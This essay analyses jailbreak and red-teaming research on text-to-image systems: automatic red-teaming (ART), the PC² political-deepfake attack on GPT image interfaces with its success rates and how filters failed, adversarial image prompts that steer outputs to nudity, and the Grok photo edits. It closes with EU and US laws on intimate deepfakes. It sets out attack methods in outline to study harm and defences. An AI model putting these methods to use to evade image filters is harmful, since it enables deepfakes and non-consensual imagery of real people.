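*ART* (2024) studies users who don't want anything prohibited. The name stands for automatic red-teaming, or searching for a system's failures by simulating attacks on it. A language model writes a harmless-looking prompt, and the generator produces an image from it. A vision-language model then analyzes the image and suggests how to bring it closer to a harmful category, and the language model revises the prompt. The process runs for 50 rounds.

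Four text classifiers then discard any prompt that looks unsafe. The generator produces five images from each remaining prompt, and six image classifiers check them. A prompt succeeds if the classifiers find at least one harmful image. Of all the prompts, 56% succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% on version 2.1 and 63% on Stable Diffusion XL. None of these models had a safety filter.

The prompts behind these rates came from a search aimed at harmful categories, so the rates don't show how often ordinary people get harmful pictures. A comparison test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a better guide. It used 255 captions of everyday photographs, and 16 of them (6.3%) led to at least one flagged picture. The classifiers raised 24 flags across 1,240 pictures, so they flagged fewer than 2%. *ART* attributes the flags mainly to oversensitive classifiers, so the true rate is probably lower. But people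 ask image generators for stranger things than everyday photographs, so the rate for real users' prompts could be higher.

Even a very low rate of accidental prohibited images matters at the scale of a commercial service. If one in a million of OpenAI's 4 billion images a week were prohibited and got past the filters, users would see 4,000 a week. A prompt filter can't do much about them because the prompts are harmless, and account bans would punish people who did nothing wrong. The service has to check the finished picture or change the model.

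For these users, the lack of control is itself the harm. Someone who asks for a picnic and gets gore has less control over the image than most attackers. The harm can also spread without a search, as when X users shared the missing-photograph request that Mindgard later adapted.

### Political pictures

A political fake usually needs much more control. For *PC²*, Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 prompts about 36 public figures. In 121 of them, a public figure appears with a politically sensitive object or makes a politically sensitive gesture. In the other 119, the image must include a politically sensitive written statement. They used the web interfaces of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all passed requests to OpenAI's gpt-image-1 generator.

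In plain language, all 240 prompts failed. The attack gives the generator enough information to work out who and what to draw, but makes it hard for the prompt filter to connect the person with the act. Its success rates were:

| Interface | Objects and gestures | Written statements | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 84.9% | 86.3% (207 of 240) |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 50.4% | 68.3% (164 of 240) |
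| GPT-5.1 | 73.6% | 79.0% | 76.3% (183 of 240) |

#### Whether the judges checked the person and the scene

An earlier version of the paper counted a prompt as successful if the system returned a picture instead of refusing, so its success rate was only a bypass rate. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reported the percentages in January 2026 without saying how the researchers judged success.

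The later conference version has a stricter rule, which requires the picture to show the intended scene and a recognisable public figure, as judged by five human annotators. The headline percentages are the same in both versions. It seems more likely that the earlier version described the rule incompletely than that every picture that got through also showed the right person and scene, which would be remarkable for a generator working from disguised prompts.

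The stricter rule makes a large difference to competing attacks. On GPT-4o, with only the prompts about objects and gestures, the results were:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DACA | 0% |
| PGJ | 5.0% |
| SurrogatePrompt | 8.3% |
| PC² with some choices made at random | 43.8% |
| PC² | 87.6% |

Choi and colleagues argue that a sexually explicit picture can be harmful even if its subject is anonymous, but a political fake only works if people recognise the public figure. DACA replaces the politician with a generic description, so its pictures show an anonymous person. PGJ substitutes harmless lookalikes, which removes the political meaning. Comparing these methods with PC² is fair only if the annotators judged PC²'s pictures by the same rule.

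If they did, this is strong evidence that a jailbreak can give description-level and instance-level control together. A particular leader would almost never appear with a particular object unless the attacker asked for both, so the steering effect should be close to the success rate. But some successes took more than one message, because the interface offered several interpretations and the researchers asked it to continue. They ran the tests in November 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced gpt-image-1.

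The study also didn't test whether anyone would believe the pictures. And some political fakes don't need to show a famous person. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) lists harmless political prompts, including one for a rural community centre that has become a polling station. Description-level control would be enough to make such a picture, which someone could then post with a false caption about what happened there.

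#### Filters that don't recognise the person

If the harm depends on who is in the picture, an image filter has to identify that person. Choi and colleagues gave several filters the 207 successful pictures from GPT-4o and 207 harmless pictures of politicians. Stable Diffusion's filter caught about 15% of the fakes at a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless pictures. LlavaGuard, which uses a vision-language model, caught 33 of the 207 (16%). With added instructions about political content, it caught 99 (48%) and wrongly flagged one harmless picture. Even then, it often described heads of state only as "a man in a suit".

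A stricter defence, which instructed the interface not to make such pictures of real people, blocked every attack. It also refused harmless requests, from 22 of 36 on GPT-5 to all 36 on GPT-4o. A less strict combination of defences, which cleaned up the prompt, filtered it, and then checked the picture with the improved LlavaGuard, let through 28 of the 240 attacks (12%).

A jailbreak was often unnecessary with Google's Nano Banana Pro, which returned pictures for 77% of the prompts in plain language and 85% with the attack. Midjourney didn't support 17 of the 36 politicians at all, and the original Nano Banana didn't support 14.

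### When a photograph supplies the identity

A private person, such as the attacker's uncle, is even harder to describe in a prompt than a politician, because the generator probably wasn't trained on pictures of him. If the attacker uploads a photograph, the prompt only has to describe the changes.

IP-Adapter is an add-on that lets a diffusion model take a picture as part of the prompt. An image encoder turns the picture into features, and extra cross-attention layers feed these to the denoising network alongside the text. A weight sets how strongly the picture influences the output.

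Chen, Dong and Xie (2025), in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, measured how well a face survives this process. The task was to replace the face in a portrait with one from a supplied picture. A face-recognition score measured how closely the result resembled a chosen target person:

| Generator | Picture of someone else | Picture of the target | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
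| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Kolors | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Comparing the first two columns of scores comes close to testing the steering effect, since only the supplied picture changes. Supplying the target's picture raised the score by 0.34 to 0.53, which is good evidence of instance-level control. The score measures similarity, so it doesn't show how often a friend would recognise the person in the pictures.

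#### Altered pictures and unsuspecting users

The last column comes from an attack on other people's requests. The attacker takes a harmless picture $x_b$ and makes a version $x_{adv}$ that looks the same to a person. To the image encoder $f$, it resembles a different picture $x_t$ that the attacker has chosen:

$$\min_{x_{adv}}\ \text{dist}\big(f(x_{adv}),f(x_t)\big)\qquad\text{while}\qquad\lVert x_{adv}-x_b\rVert\le\epsilon$$

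The function dist measures how far apart the two sets of features are, and $\epsilon$ limits how much the picture can change. The attacker posts the altered picture online and waits for someone to use it as a prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a user downloads an altered copy of a painting to imitate its style. With the picture at full weight, NudeNet detected nudity in 54% to 81% of the results, depending on the generator. With unaltered paintings, it detected nudity in at most 2%. The attacker needs access only to the image encoder that the service uses, which is often public.

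The user here suffers the same harm as in *ART*, but the attacker intended it. According to Chen and colleagues, the attacker wants to make the service look biased towards sexual content. Any sexual picture would achieve this, so the attacker needs only category-level control.

A test with a clothes-shopping tool shows how an attacker who controls only the category of an image can still harm a particular person. The tool shows how a garment would look on someone in a photograph. Altering the garment pictures raised the rate of detected nudity from 0.2% to 56%. If shoppers upload photographs of themselves, the result could be a sexual image of a real person whom the attacker has never seen. Because the victim unknowingly supplies the identity, the harm can go beyond what the attacker controls.

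Filters can block these results, but the user still doesn't get the picture they asked for. Concept removal has the same limitation, because the encoder has already misread the supplied picture. Training the encoder to resist small alterations worked better and brought the results closer to what the user wanted.

#### The Grok image edits

Someone who wants to abuse another person's likeness may not need any of these techniques. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images with simple requests. UA.News, relaying a Politico report, says in *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* that the results included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini.

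This was mainly a lack of adequate safeguards rather than a jailbreak, since users didn't have to disguise what they wanted. A study that tested only disguised prompts would miss it. Yet users could control most of the picture with a few words about clothing, because the photograph already fixed the face and could also fix the pose and background.

A supplied photograph also makes misuse harder to detect. The text prompt may contain no name for a filter to catch, and a request to change someone's clothes is often innocent. Even if a filter recognises the person, the photograph doesn't show whether they have agreed to the edit.

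### Whether an uncontrolled attack is less serious

The best argument that a jailbreak is less serious when the attacker can't control the image is that it gives them little they didn't already have. Anyone who wants a generic violent or sexual picture can run an open model with its filter switched off. A jailbreak of a commercial service adds something important if it produces a convincing picture of a chosen person, which requires control over what the image shows.

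This argument works well for political deception. DACA's pictures got past the filters but were useless as fakes of a politician. The argument is weaker for generic material, because running an open model takes some skill and suitable hardware, while anyone with a phone can use a commercial service. A jailbreak that spreads as text could reach people who would never have set up their own generator.

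The argument that control changes the harm fails completely for child sexual abuse material, which is prohibited whether or not the person who made it chose the scene. It also fails for people who see prohibited content by accident.

The most serious objection is that attackers can use more than one tool, as Mindgard's researchers did with their face swaps. Suppose a jailbreak returns a picture of the right category in 10% of attempts but gives no control over the face. If a separate editing step then adds the chosen person's face successfully 80% of the time, 8% of attempts (0.10 × 0.80) end in a picture of that person. A test of the jailbreak alone would show no instance-level control and could badly underestimate the danger.

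A lack of control therefore makes an attack less worrying only if the harm depends on showing a particular person or event and the attacker can't add the missing part afterwards. In sexual abuse of a person's likeness, attackers can often add the person with face-swapping and editing tools. It is harder to add what is missing from a political fake that depends on who is doing what, although editing can help there too.

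### What the EU and US rules depend on

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began banning AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images, often called nudification apps, on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky (2026) quotes the provisions in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers publication instead. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic fakes, or to threaten to do so. The two laws use different tests:

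| Rule | Identifiable person | Consent | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material | Required | Explicit consent makes it lawful | Required for users, but not always for providers |
| EU ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material | Not required | Irrelevant | Required for users, but not always for providers |
| US offence of publishing intimate fakes of adults | Required | Consent to publication makes it lawful | The publisher must act knowingly, and must intend harm or cause it |
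| US offence of publishing intimate fakes of minors | Required | Irrelevant | The publisher must intend to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse sexual desire |

All four rules also depend on what the picture shows. Other US laws cover child sexual abuse material more broadly, so the rule in the last row isn't the only protection for minors.

#### When a provider is responsible

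The EU ban applies to a provider if making such material is the system's intended purpose. It can also apply if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards that account for foreseeable misuse. A user breaks the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making the material.

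The word "reproducible" links the rule to how much control users have over the image. Grok's edits seem to fit the rule well, because users could supply a photograph, make a simple request and get the result. It is less clear whether the rule covers a jailbreak that produces an intimate image of a chosen person once in several hundred attempts. The provider might argue that the result isn't reproducible or that its safeguards were reasonable, and a regulator could reply that jailbreaks are foreseeable misuse. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

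The ban applies to "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", so it may not cover every bikini picture of the kind that helped prompt it. It also exempts edits that don't expose more of a person's intimate parts or change the sexual activity shown.

Neither law prohibits a political fake unless the picture is also sexual. The AI Act does require providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format, and Jarovsky notes that the grace period for older systems ended the day the ban began. Generic violent pictures also fall outside both laws, even if a service shows them to someone who asked for a picture of a picnic.

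#### Enforcement

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, The Brussels Times reports.

The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Because these sites are intended for undressing people, their providers can't rely on the argument about reproducible outcomes, but getting the sites taken down is difficult.

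The Take It Down Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a way for people to report intimate images of themselves. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The person in the image doesn't have to show which system made it or whether anyone used a jailbreak.
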